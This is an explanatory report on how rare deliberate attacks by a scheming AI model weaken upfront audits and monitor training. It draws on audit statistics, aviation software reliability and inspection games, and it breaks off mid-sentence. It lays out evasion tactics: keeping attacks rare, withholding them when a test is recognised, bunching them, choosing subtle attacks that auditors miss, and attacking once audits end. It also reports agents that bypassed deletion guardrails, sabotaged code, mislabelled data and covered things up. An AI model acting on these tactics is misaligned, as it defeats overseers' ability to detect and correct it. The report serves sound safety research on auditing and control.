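# Rare attacks by scheming AI models and their effect on the training of monitors

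## Rare attacks, audits and monitors explained

In AI safety research, *scheming* means that an AI model pursues hidden aims while deliberately appearing to do what its developers want. A scheming model might behave well almost all the time and do something harmful only rarely. Developers have two main defences against such a model. They can audit its behaviour before release and monitor it afterwards. Rare attacks make auditing harder and, less obviously, monitoring too, because monitoring software usually has to learn from examples of attacks, and a model that rarely attacks provides few of them.

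### Scheming and untrusted models

Definitions of scheming vary slightly between papers. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a search for real-world incidents in openly available material, defines it as "covert misalignment", where misalignment means that a system's goals differ from the intentions or interests of the people who develop or deploy it. An agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks by itself with tools such as a file system or a web browser, may be misaligned if it openly disregards an instruction. But it hides nothing, so the study would class its behaviour as "scheming-related" at most.

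*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique that compares research on scheming with the old attempts to teach language to apes, divides the idea further. The statement that AI systems scheme may combine three claims: that they have goals that diverge from human ones, that they tend to pursue those goals on their own initiative, and that they know about the divergence and use subterfuge to conceal it. Evidence for one of these claims is not automatically evidence for the others. For instance, some of the coding agents in *Scheming in the wild* got around guardrails against deleting files, and people lost important files as a result. Nobody wanted this, but it does not by itself show that the agents had any aim beyond finishing the job.

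An *untrusted model* is a capable model that might be scheming and that nobody has yet shown to be safe. The term comes from a branch of research called AI control, which *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) contrasts with alignment (LLM stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots). Alignment research tries to make a model less likely to take undesirable actions. Control research assumes that the model may be an adversary and tries to limit the harm it could do. Calling a model untrusted is a precaution, like a bank's rule that large withdrawals need two signatures, and doesn't imply that the model is scheming.

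In this report, an *attack* is a deliberate harmful action by the model, not an error. The model's *attack rate*, *p*, is the share of its actions that are attacks.

### The audit and the monitor

An *upfront audit* is a check of a sample of the model's actions before deployment. In the simplest version, the developer gives the model a fixed number of tasks, inspects its actions, and holds back the release if any of them is an attack. An audit can also be used to forecast how often the model will misbehave after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) recommends that developers state before release the rates of misbehaviour they expect, then test these forecasts against what users encounter.

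The central claim of AI-control research on this point is that a model can pass an audit if it attacks rarely enough, because the audit checks only a limited sample of its actions.

A *monitor* is a classifier (a program that sorts things into categories) or an AI model that scores another model's actions for signs of misbehaviour. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by Yoshua Bengio and many co-authors, a monitor can examine a model's inputs, outputs, internal computations or chain of thought, which is the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer. If the monitor finds something, the operator can log it, filter it, flag it or shut the system down. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring* notes that some monitors block actions as they happen, while others go through old logs or flag finished tasks for a human to review.

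The usual way to build a classifier is to train it on labelled examples. Someone collects records of what models have done, and a labeller (often a person, sometimes another model) marks each record as an attack or as harmless. The attacks are called *positive examples* and the harmless actions *negative examples*. As in a medical test, "positive" means that the thing being tested for is present. The training program runs each record through the classifier, which gives it a score, say between 0 and 1. The program then compares the score with the label and adjusts the classifier's internal numbers slightly, so that attacks score higher next time and harmless actions lower. After many rounds, the classifier can score records that nobody has labelled.

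Someone still has to decide how high a score is too high. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of detectors for jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules), set this threshold using 200 harmless prompts from a curated collection in one setting and harmless prompts from real users in another. Each threshold was meant to be one that only 1% or 5% of harmless prompts would cross. The study then measured the actual share on fresh prompts, since a threshold that suits tidy prompts may not suit the ones that real people type. Setting a threshold this way requires no attacks, only harmless examples, which are easy to get because any system in use produces them constantly.

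A low attack rate hurts the monitor's training in two ways. The monitor has too few examples of attacks to learn from, and the labels become unreliable. An attack that nobody notices goes into the training data as a harmless action, and an odd but innocent action may be labeled as an attack.

Scheming is difficult to label even for people reading the record directly. Under the guide for human annotators in *SchemeArena* (2026), a project that tests agents for scheming, an agent schemes if it pursues a long-term goal of protecting itself or gaining power and deliberately hides that it is doing so. One of the guide's examples of hiding is an agent that "fixes" a bug and intentionally adds needless complexity. But human programmers often add needless complexity with no hidden motive, so the label depends on the agent's intention, which is not in the log.

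Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack the examples they need to test such a detector. These are examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. One doubtful case comes from MASK, a set of prompts for measuring how honest models are. The prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who knows of an incident at a secure facility, and the President asks whether the documents there are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that they were, which is dishonest by the rules of MASK. But the model wrote its reply as a scene from a thriller, with details such as a ramrod posture and a steady voice, and Smith and colleagues doubt that it "believed" the situation was real. A monitor trained on many examples like this might learn to detect fiction instead of deception.

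With an untrusted model there is a further difficulty, which is that the model under suspicion may itself influence which examples exist.

### Sensitivity, false positives and precision

Three measures describe how well a monitor or an auditor performs, and an example shows how they differ. A school nurse checks 1,000 children for head lice, 10 of whom have lice. The nurse correctly flags 8 of the 10 but also wrongly flags 20 of the 990 who have none.

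*Sensitivity* is the share of children with lice whom the nurse catches (8 out of 10, or 80%). The *false positive rate* is the share of healthy children whom she wrongly picks out (20 out of 990, or about 2%). *Precision* is the share of the children she picks out who have lice (8 out of 28, or about 29%). The nurse seems to do well on the first two measures, but most of the children she sends home don't have lice.

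If only one of the 1,000 children has lice next year and the nurse is exactly as good as before, she will still send home about 20 healthy children, because there are about as many healthy children to misjudge. Her precision drops to roughly 4% only because lice have become rarer.

Having few cases also makes it hard to measure the nurse's sensitivity. With ten cases, the school could form a rough estimate. With only one, she either catches it or misses it, so the estimate is 100% or 0%, neither of which means much. Similarly, if real attacks are scarce, a monitor's developer has few examples for training or testing it.

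### A running example

Some numbers give the problem a size. They are illustrative round numbers, not measurements of any real system.

A developer audits 10,000 of a model's actions before deployment. Once deployed, the model takes 10 million actions. Its attack rate is 1 in 100,000, so *p* = 0.00001. The expected number of attacks in any batch of actions is the size of the batch times *p*:

- in the audit, 10,000 × 0.00001 = 0.1 attacks
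- in deployment, 10,000,000 × 0.00001 = 100 attacks

An expected number of 0.1 means that if ten developers each ran such an audit on such a model, they would find about one attack between them. The 100 attacks in deployment are also an average. Even a developer who somehow found all 100 would have only those as positive examples, alongside 9,999,900 negative ones. How much 100 attacks matter depends on what each of them does. A hundred botched spreadsheets probably wouldn't matter much, but even one hidden flaw in security software might.

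The example assumes that the model attacks at the same rate in the audit as in deployment. This assumption favours the auditor, because a scheming model could recognise the audit and not attack until it ended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests.

### Accidents and attacks

Some developers report how often their deployed systems misbehave, but the cause can't be determined from the rate alone. A rate of one harmful action in 100,000 could result from scheming or from a bug.

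AI models, like all complicated software, sometimes fail by accident. An agent might delete the wrong folder once in 100,000 tasks because of an unusual combination of file names. This is a rare accidental failure. It is equally likely whether or not anyone is watching, and it appears in an audit as often as the audit includes that combination of file names. Once someone finds the failure, engineers can usually recreate the conditions and reproduce it. The agent also makes no effort to disguise what it did from the person who labels the record.

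A model that attacks deliberately would keep its attacks rare because frequent attacks would give it away. It might also choose when to attack, so that the few attacks people catch are a poor guide to the ones they miss. In the running example, the expected counts are 0.1 and 100 for both accidents and attacks, but what a monitor could learn from a hundred attacks may be very different from what it could learn from a hundred accidents. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities*, published in March 2026, also distinguishes accidental error from intentional misbehaviour, and its experiments tested whether a model could keep to a chosen low rate.

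In practice the line can be hard to find. Smith and colleagues borrow a scale from the study of animals. At one end is an opossum that plays dead by instinct, and at the other is a poker player who bluffs because of what she thinks her opponent will believe. In between is a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to relieve itself, and then plays in the garden. It may be fooling its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens doors. One way to find out is to change the situation and see what the dog does when its owner is plainly sceptical. Researchers can run this kind of experiment more easily on models than on dogs, but an action that occurs once in 100,000 times gives them very little to experiment on.

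Deliberate low-rate attack is a hypothesis about what models might do, and no one has observed it. A model that did it well would leave few traces, so the lack of observations is weaker evidence against it than it would otherwise be. But a hypothesis whose lack of evidence can be explained this way also deserves some suspicion.

The evidence for the components of scheming is mixed. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies and rated strategic deception "weakly plausible". This rating means that the evidence points that way but has serious weaknesses, not that the risk is small. They could not tell whether the models in these studies were pursuing goals or matching patterns in artificial prompts. The review also covers only systems available up to mid-2025. The *International AI Safety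 Report 2026*, published in February 2026, reached a similar view of the capabilities a model would need to escape human control, including evasion of oversight. Researchers had seen rudimentary forms of these capabilities in laboratories, but models did not show them consistently in deployment.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes more recent frontier models that sabotaged code and mislabelled data while acting as agents. The mislabelling is a concern for anyone who wants to use models to label a monitor's training examples. However, these are case studies of behaviour that researchers could see, and they don't show a model spacing out its attacks to avoid detection.

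Developers have reached similar conclusions about their own models. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that it did not believe its Claude Mythos Preview had dangerous coherent goals. It had, however, seen that the model was willing to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, and that earlier versions had, in rare cases, actively tried to cover things up. A month earlier, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's case for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from its misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". METR added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. It is reasonable to take comfort from that record, but only to the extent that someone would have noticed an attack, which is the monitor's job.

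## What statistics says about an audit that finds nothing

If an auditor checks 10,000 actions and finds no attack, the attack rate is probably not very high. A simple calculation shows how high it could still be. Engineers have long used this calculation for aircraft software, and medical statisticians have used it for drug trials. But its assumptions fit faulty machines better than they fit scheming AI models.

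### The chance of a clean audit

Suppose for now that each action has the same probability *p* of being an attack, that one action has no bearing on the next, and that the auditor recognises every attack. The chance that the first action is harmless is then 1 − *p*. The chance that the first two are both harmless is (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*), and for all *n* audited actions it is

chance of a clean audit = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

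In the running example, the chance of a clean audit is 0.99999 to the power of 10,000, or about 0.905. About nine audits in ten come out clean, although the model goes on to make about 100 attacks in deployment. Kaur (2026) gives the same figure in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, in a table of what safety tests of different sizes can miss. Frequent misbehaviour is much easier to find. If a model does harm once in 100 trials, a test of 520 prompts has a 0.5% chance of coming out clean.

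A clean audit should therefore change the developer's mind very little when attacks are rare. Suppose the developer starts out thinking it equally likely that the model never attacks and that it attacks once in 100,000 actions. A model that never attacks always passes the audit, and one that attacks at this rate passes 90.5% of the time. After a clean audit, the probability that the model is the attacker falls from 50% to 47.5% (0.905 ÷ 1.905).

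Kaur makes a similar comparison between a given rate of harm and half that rate, for a test of 520 prompts. At a rate of 1 in 100, a clean result is 1.4 times as strong as evidence as a single observed failure. At 1 in 100,000, the single failure is about 266 times as strong as the clean result. Clean tests are therefore quite informative about common kinds of harm.

### The rule of three

The developer doesn't know *p*, so the formula has to run backwards. For which values of *p* would a clean audit have been a surprise? By convention, statisticians draw the line at a 5% chance:

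- (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
- taking logarithms, *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3
- when *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*
- so *n* × *p* is about 3, and *p* is about 3/*n*

Under the *rule of three*, if nothing happens in *n* independent trials, rates up to about 3/*n* remain possible at 95% confidence. For example, if 1,500 patients take a new painkiller and none has a bad reaction, the true rate of bad reactions could still be as high as 1 in 500. The approximation is fairly accurate even for small samples. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for AI evaluation, reports no events among 20 components and calculates an exact upper limit of 13.9%, compared with 15% from the rule of three.

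"95% confidence" means that if the true rate were above the limit, fewer than one audit in 20 would find nothing. It is easy to misread as a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit. To calculate that probability, the developer would also need to assume how likely different rates were before the audit began.

The audit in the running example excludes only rates above 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times the model's real attack rate. A larger audit excludes more:

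| Audited actions | Chance that the model in the example passes | Highest rate still possible | Expected attacks in deployment at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90% | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 37% | 3 in 100,000 | 300 |
| 300,000 | 5% | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 30 million | practically zero | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

So the developer has to audit about 300,000 actions to rule out an attack rate of 1 in 100,000. A rate just below that would still mean nearly 100 attacks. To rule out more than one expected attack, the developer would have to audit three times as many actions as the model will ever take in deployment.

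*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) forecasts failures in deployment with the same multiplication as the last column. It warns that this is a first approximation that does not model correlated, adaptive or adversarial behaviour, and a scheming model's behaviour could be all three.

A developer could plausibly audit 300,000 actions. Producing the actions is fairly easy because many copies of a model can run at once, but judging them takes much more work. At five minutes per action, one person would need about 12 years of full-time work. Another AI model could do most of the judging, but it may miss more than a person would.

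### An auditor who misses attacks

Suppose that the auditor's sensitivity, *s*, is below 100%. An audited action now reveals an attack only if it is an attack and the auditor notices, and the probability of that is *p* × *s*. Putting *p* × *s* in place of *p* gives

- chance of a clean audit = (1 − *ps*)ⁿ
- highest rate still possible = 3/(*ns*)

An auditor who catches half of the attacks has in effect checked half as many actions. In the running example, sensitivity has the following effect:

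| Sensitivity | Chance that the model passes | Highest rate still possible after 10,000 actions | Actions needed to exclude 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90.5% | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 50% | 95.1% | 6 in 10,000 | 600,000 |
| 10% | 99.0% | 30 in 10,000 | 3 million |
| 1% | 99.9% | 300 in 10,000 | 30 million |

If an audit detects only about 3 in 10,000 attacks, the 95% upper confidence limit on the attack rate reaches 100%, so a clean audit of 10,000 actions doesn't rule out any attack rate. A model that attacked with every action would pass about one time in 20.

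The formula leaves out false positives, on the assumption that a reviewer rechecks every flagged action and clears the innocent ones. With a false positive rate of 1%, the audit would produce about 100 false alarms, and most audits would contain no real attack. A reviewer who gets used to dismissing flags may dismiss a real attack, which lowers *s*.

A developer can estimate *s* by planting known attacks among the audited actions and counting how many the auditor catches. Kaur recommends a similar check, the positive control, in which testers run their procedure on a model they know to be capable of the harm. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests succeed on them. Without that figure, nobody can tell how much evidence a clean result provides.

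The estimate of *s* has its own margin of error. If the auditor catches all 20 planted attacks, a miss rate of up to 13.9% is still possible, so the sensitivity could be as low as 86%. That would raise the upper limit on *p* by only about a sixth. Whether the planted attacks resemble the real ones matters far more.

A deliberate attacker can choose how visible its attacks are. Suppose that an auditor catches 95% of crude attacks and 5% of subtle ones, and that the developer plants equal numbers of each to measure the auditor's sensitivity. The measured sensitivity is 50%, and the upper limit on the attack rate after 10,000 clean actions is 6 in 10,000. If the model makes only subtle attacks, the relevant sensitivity is 5% and the limit should be 60 in 10,000. The developer's limit would be too low by a factor of ten even though the developer followed the procedure correctly.

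### Actions that are not independent

Test prompts often come in families, such as 25 rewordings of one request. If a model refuses the first version, it will probably refuse the others too, so an auditor learns less from 25 clean results in one family than from 25 on unrelated prompts. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each family and *ρ* (rho) measures how alike the results within a family are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With families of 25 and a modest *ρ* of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 10,000 actions count as about 2,900, and the limit rises from 3 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000. Kaur describes this as a rough guide and prefers a model of the dependence itself.

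The unit of counting can also hide the problem. In its model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur notes that the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted prompts. Users receive individual responses, but readers can't calculate the rate per response from the published numbers. The same issue arises with agents. A single task may involve hundreds of actions that all follow from one early decision, so an audit of 10,000 actions may cover only 100 tasks.

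A deliberate attacker could take advantage of this by bunching its attacks. Suppose the 100 attacks in the running example come in one unbroken run, and the audit is like a single stretch of 10,000 actions from a random point in the deployment. The stretch would overlap the run only about once in 1,000 tries, so the audit would come out clean 99.9% of the time instead of 90%. An auditor can undo this by picking individual actions at random from all 10 million, because the order of the attacks then makes no difference. But this works only after deployment, since there are no deployed actions to pick from before then.

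### A model that behaves differently in the audit

A clean audit gives an upper limit on the rate of attacks under the conditions of the audit. To infer anything about deployment, the developer has to assume that deployment resembles the audit. Kaur states formally that without some assumption linking the test to deployment, a clean test places no upper limit on the rate of harm in deployment. All the harm could occur in situations that the test almost never includes.

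This can happen without any scheming. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were at least three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. But the real queries were a sample of ordinary use, and the test prompts may be closer to what people with bad intentions type. Kaur knows of no large public collection that would settle this.

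Developers who know how the test differs from deployment can correct for the difference. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a method that can do this. It assumes a more realistic audit, in which the developer does find failures, fixes each one or plans for it, and needs to know when to stop. The method puts an upper limit on the probability that the next output contains a kind of failure that nobody has seen yet. This limit remains valid however often the developer checks it, whereas an ordinary confidence limit becomes unreliable if the developer keeps checking and stops when the result looks good.

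Li and colleagues prove that, in their basic setting, the probability of an unseen failure can only fall as testing continues, and approaches zero. They tried the method on records of real coding agents, where it gave tighter limits than older estimates. The basic setting assumes that test inputs are drawn independently from the same mix of tasks as in deployment. One extension allows for a different mix, and another lets an AI judge replace some human labelling.

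A scheming model may behave differently on the *same* task if it believes the task is a test. Suppose it recognises a share *r* of the audited actions as tests, never attacks in those, and otherwise attacks at its usual rate. The highest rate still possible becomes 3/(*ns*(1 − *r*)). If the model recognises 90% of the tests, the effect is the same as if the auditor missed 90% of the attacks. If it recognises every test, the audit puts no upper limit on the attack rate.

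Although *r* and *s* have the same effect in the formula, the developer can measure only one of them with planted attacks, which show whether the auditor would notice an attack but not whether the model held one back. A larger audit may not help either. Kaur argues that if a model adopts a single policy once it infers that it is being tested, that choice limits what all the results together can reveal. Ten thousand well-behaved actions may then be evidence of only one decision to behave well.

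An auditor could try to provoke attacks instead of waiting for them. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a provocation campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign is then as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts would be for a harm that occurs once in 1,000 trials. Provocation can therefore reduce the number of prompts an audit needs. But the 90% has to come from a positive control, and Kaur warns that this figure will be too high if the tested model detects the evaluation and the control did not.

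A deliberate attacker can break every assumption behind the rule of three. Dependence between actions is the least serious problem, because statisticians can often estimate how much it weakens the limit. Poor sensitivity is worse, because the attacker can choose attacks that the audit is likely to miss. A difference in behaviour between audit and deployment is the most serious, because it can remove the limit altogether with no sign in the results.

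### The older argument about software

Engineers had this argument about aircraft long before anyone had it about AI. Some flight-control systems must have a failure probability of no more than one in a billion. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) used the same formula for a run of tests without failures to work out how long it would take to show this. If the failure probability is one in a billion per ten-hour flight, testing one copy of the system would take an average of 1,141,550 years to produce one failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

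They also examined two ways around the problem. One is for developers to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. But if that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to become reliable enough, and testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last of those bugs.

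The other way is to have three teams write the program separately and let the three versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli objected that nobody can test whether the failures are independent. They cited an experiment by Knight and Leveson that ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and far more versions failed together than independence would predict. Testers might run such a system for 100 years, see no joint failure, and still be wrong about its reliability by a factor of several hundred.

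This objection applies to multiplying the strengths of several AI safeguards. Two auditors who each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their mistakes are independent, but 10% if they miss the same attacks. A scheming model would have every reason to choose attacks that both auditors miss.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) came to a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They found that even a combination of the available kinds of evidence, including testing, redundancy and good engineering practice, often fell several orders of magnitude short of what some applications required. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) thought the basic message still held, but complained that other writers had credited them with a fixed numerical limit, such as 1 in 10,000. They had meant only that there is some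 limit to the reliability each kind of evidence can demonstrate, and that more money or better technology can move that limit.

By 2011 computers had become so cheap that engineers could simulate enormous numbers of tests. Littlewood and Strigini observed that the main doubts were now whether the simulated conditions were realistic and whether the program that marked the results could be trusted. The same doubts arise for an AI developer who can audit 300,000 actions. The model may not take the audit for real use, and the auditor may not recognize an attack.

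### What prior evidence can add

Strigini (2025) points out in a talk on the continuing debate that airliners are very safe, although nobody demonstrated a failure rate of one in a billion before they flew. He suggests that a formal argument can show that a grand claim is outlandish and still support a more modest one, usually after someone finds the evidence the argument turns out to need. Much of that evidence is about how engineers designed and checked the system. Littlewood and Strigini argue that such evidence bears mainly on the "probability of perfection", the chance that the system has no relevant faults at all. It is little help in judging whether an imperfect system fails once in a thousand runs or once in a million.

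Even in aviation, a long clean record does not rule out a rare failure. In June 2020, all three primary flight-control computers of an Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously as it landed in Taipei, and the crew stopped it about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The software had been used on more than 8.7 million flights with no other known case. By the rule of three, a clean record of that length is still consistent with a failure rate as high as about 1 in 2.9 million flights.

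The developer can use Bayes' rule to include prior evidence in the calculation, but may not be able to defend a precise belief about how likely each possible attack rate is. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) uses a method in which the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, considers every complete set of prior beliefs consistent with them, and reports the most pessimistic result.

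For example, suppose that a developer can justify a 90% probability that the model never attacks, but can say nothing about the other 10%. The developer wants to test the claim that the attack rate is at most 1 in 100,000. The most pessimistic assumption is that all of the other 10% lies just above that rate, where a clean audit reduces it least. After 10,000 clean actions, the probability that the claim is false falls only from 10% to 9.1%. Reducing it to 5% takes about 75,000 clean actions, a quarter of the 300,000 that the rule of three requires. The two standards differ slightly, because this 5% is the probability that the claim is false, which the rule of three does not give.

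The amount of auditing needed depends heavily on the starting figure. By the same arithmetic, a developer who began with 95% instead of 90% would need none. The calculation also assumes that actions are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows how an assessor can do without that assumption, but every statistical method still needs a link between test and deployment.

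For an AI model, the starting figure would have to come from something other than more observation of the same sort, such as knowledge of how the model was trained or evidence from its internal computations. Aircraft engineers can read the program and sometimes prove things about it, though Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property of software later turned out to be false. AI developers have less evidence to draw on, because they train a model's behaviour instead of writing it line by line. For harms too rare to test, Kaur advises developers to say openly that a clean result cannot certify their absence, and to name the other evidence they are relying on.

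## Whether a model could keep its attacks to a chosen low rate

A scheming model that tried to pass an audit by attacking rarely would need to choose an attack rate and keep to it. Game theory offers some guidance on which rate it might choose. Experiments on whether a model could keep to that rate have so far given mixed results.

### An inspection game

An *inspection game* is between an inspector who can't check everything and an inspectee who is tempted to break a rule. Game theorists developed these games in the 1960s with arms-control treaties in mind, and have since applied them to smuggling, tax and pollution (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, *Inspection and crime prevention*, 2013).

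Suppose that an audit always catches a violation in time to prevent any harm. The inspector loses 1 for each audit and 1,000 for each violation it misses. The inspectee gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 99 from a detected one. The two sides can use different units because nobody adds their payoffs.

| | Inspectee obeys | Inspectee violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector audits | inspector −1, inspectee 0 | inspector −1, inspectee −99 |
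| Inspector doesn't audit | inspector 0, inspectee 0 | inspector −1,000, inspectee +1 |

Neither side can settle on doing the same thing every time. If the inspector never audited, the inspectee would always violate. The inspector would then start auditing everything, the inspectee would stop violating, and the inspector would have no reason to go on paying for audits. The only way out of this circle is for both sides to act at random, at rates that leave the other side nothing to gain by changing. Game theorists call this a mixed equilibrium. If *a* is the share of actions that the inspector audits and *p* is the share that are violations, then

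- the inspectee gets 0 from obeying and (1 − *a*) × 1 − *a* × 99 from violating, and these are equal when *a* = 1/100
- the inspector pays 1 for an audit and an average of *p* × 1,000 for not auditing, and these are equal when *p* = 1/1,000

So the inspector audits 1% of actions, and 1 action in 1,000 is a violation. At that audit rate, an inspectee who keeps violating until caught breaks even on average, because it gains 99 from the 99 violations it gets away with and then loses 99 when it is caught.

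Each side's rate depends on the other side's payoffs, not its own. The violation rate equals what the inspector loses by doing an audit divided by what it loses by missing a violation, because that rate leaves the inspector indifferent between auditing and not auditing. If more than 1 action in 1,000 were a violation, the inspector would do better to audit everything, and the inspectee would then do better not to violate. If fewer were, the inspector would stop auditing, and the inspectee would violate more. In the same way, the audit rate depends only on what the inspectee stands to gain and lose.

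It follows that a harsher penalty doesn't reduce violations. If the penalty for a detected violation is 999 instead of 99, the inspector can audit 1 action in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100, and the violation rate stays the same. Tsebelis (1990) applied this reasoning to the police in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*. But in *Does Punishment Matter?*, Pradiptyo (2007) rebuilt the payoffs from empirical studies and found that severity may affect offending. The result also depends on who gets the fine. In Kolokoltsov and colleagues' version, the inspector keeps it, so a bigger fine makes auditing more attractive and violations rarer.

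Here the developer is the inspector and a scheming model is the inspectee. The attack rate in the running example, 1 in 100,000, is the equilibrium if a missed attack is 100,000 times as bad for the developer as an audit. Cheaper or more sensitive audits would lower the attack rate. With a sensitivity of 50%, the developer has to audit twice as often to deter the model, and the attack rate also doubles because each audit prevents only half as much harm. If the sensitivity is below 1%, a model with the payoffs in the table would attack even if the developer audited every action.

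### Announcing the audits in advance

At this equilibrium, the inspector loses an average of 1 per action, which is no better than auditing everything. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) works out what the inspector gains by committing in advance to a random schedule, building on Michael Maschler's work from the 1960s. An inspector is well placed to make such a commitment, but an inspectee is not, because it would have to publish a schedule of its violations.

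In the example, the inspector announces that a roulette wheel, or another device whose odds the inspectee can verify, will pick 1% of actions for audit. The inspectee then does equally well by violating or obeying. The inspector could make obeying the better choice by auditing very slightly more than 1%, so in von Stengel's solution the inspectee always obeys. The inspector's average loss is now 0.01 per action instead of 1, all of it from audits.

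The audit rate is the same, but the inspector can no longer cut back on audits in response to good behaviour, so the inspectee has no reason to violate occasionally to take advantage of such cuts. This is a reason for AI developers to continue random audits after release, at a published rate that they don't lower after a long clean record. Avenhaus and Okada (1992) allowed for false alarms in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* and still concluded that, under reasonable assumptions, an inspectee who knows the procedure in advance will comply.

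The deterrence lasts only while audits remain. In von Stengel's full game, the inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a longer period, and the inspectee can count them. With three days, one inspection and a penalty equal to the gain from one violation, the inspector's best schedule is to inspect on the first day with probability 1/4, on the second with probability 1/4 and on the third with probability 1/2. The inspectee obeys until the inspection has happened and then violates on every remaining day. It commits two violations if the inspection comes on the first day, one if it comes on the second and none if it comes on the third, for an average of 0.75.

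An upfront audit is like an inspection schedule with all the inspections at the start. A model that knew the audit was over would have nothing left to deter it, like an inspectee after the last inspection.

More encouragingly for developers, von Stengel also finds that an inspector's best schedule doesn't depend on how many violations have already succeeded, so an inspector who has missed some can still follow it. He proves that this is true only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to what the inspectee would have gained from it.

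### Where a model may not fit the game

The inspector has to know what the inspectee wants to arrive at 1%, and a developer doesn't know what a scheming model wants. If the model valued a successful attack at 10 instead of 1, the developer would have to audit about 9% of its actions. If it valued a single decisive attack at 10,000, the developer would have to audit about 99%.

It is also unclear what a model would lose if the developer caught it. The developer might retrain or withdraw it, but this is a loss only to a model that cares about keeping its present aims or continuing to exist. An announcement of audits also deters only a model that believes it. Treaty inspectors can make their random choice in front of both sides, but a model that has often seen invented scenarios in tests may not trust what it reads about audits.

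The inspectee in the game has stable aims and weighs payoffs consistently, but current models may do neither. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, make deployment decisions, with the option of looking at safety evidence first, at a cost. The models mostly explained their choices in terms of expected value and often cited probabilities, but the probabilities had little effect on what they chose. The way the evidence was framed could change close decisions a great deal, and the models seldom mentioned it. These decisions were not about whether to attack, but a model that explains its choices by expected value and makes them on other grounds is unlikely to arrive at the equilibrium rate.

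Training could produce something like an inspection game without any calculation by the model. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a "solver" that may give a persuasive wrong answer and an "auditor" that may check it, with training rewards in place of payoffs. The paper calls a behaviour "incentivized" only in the sense that training makes it more likely. As in an inspection game, each side's rate at equilibrium depends on the other side's rewards. But models change gradually during training, and the paper notes that the two sides will not in general settle at the equilibrium, so the rate of misbehaviour might keep changing. The experiments were about errors in code, so they provide no direct evidence about deliberate attacks.

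Von Stengel's inspectee remembers every inspection so far, but a deployed model runs as many copies at once, and one copy usually can't tell whether another has already attacked or been caught. This also makes it harder for the model to wait until the audits run out, unless something in its tasks reveals that they have.

A low attack rate is harder to keep if every copy of a model reasons in the same way about the same task, because either all of them will attack or none will. For the copies to attack once in 100,000 actions without communicating, each would have to choose at random, as if rolling a die with 100,000 sides. A model could avoid choosing at random by attacking only in some rare kind of situation, but its attack rate would then depend on how often that situation came up.

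### Whether models can roll dice

The model would have to control its attack rate fairly accurately. In the running example, a model that aimed for 1 attack in 100,000 actions but made 1 in 10,000 would pass the audit 37% of the time instead of 90%. At 1 in 1,000, it would almost never pass. At 1 in 100 million, it would probably not attack at all in 10 million actions.

In January 2026, Zhao, Du and Wang reported in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* that models are poor at drawing random numbers from a given probability distribution without outside tools. They tested 11 models on 15 distributions, from a weighted coin and the bell curve to much less familiar ones. In batch generation, a model produced 1,000 numbers in a single response, so it could see the numbers it had already given. In independent requests, the researchers asked 1,000 separate times for one number. A model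 passed on a distribution if a standard statistical test found no significant difference between its numbers and that distribution.

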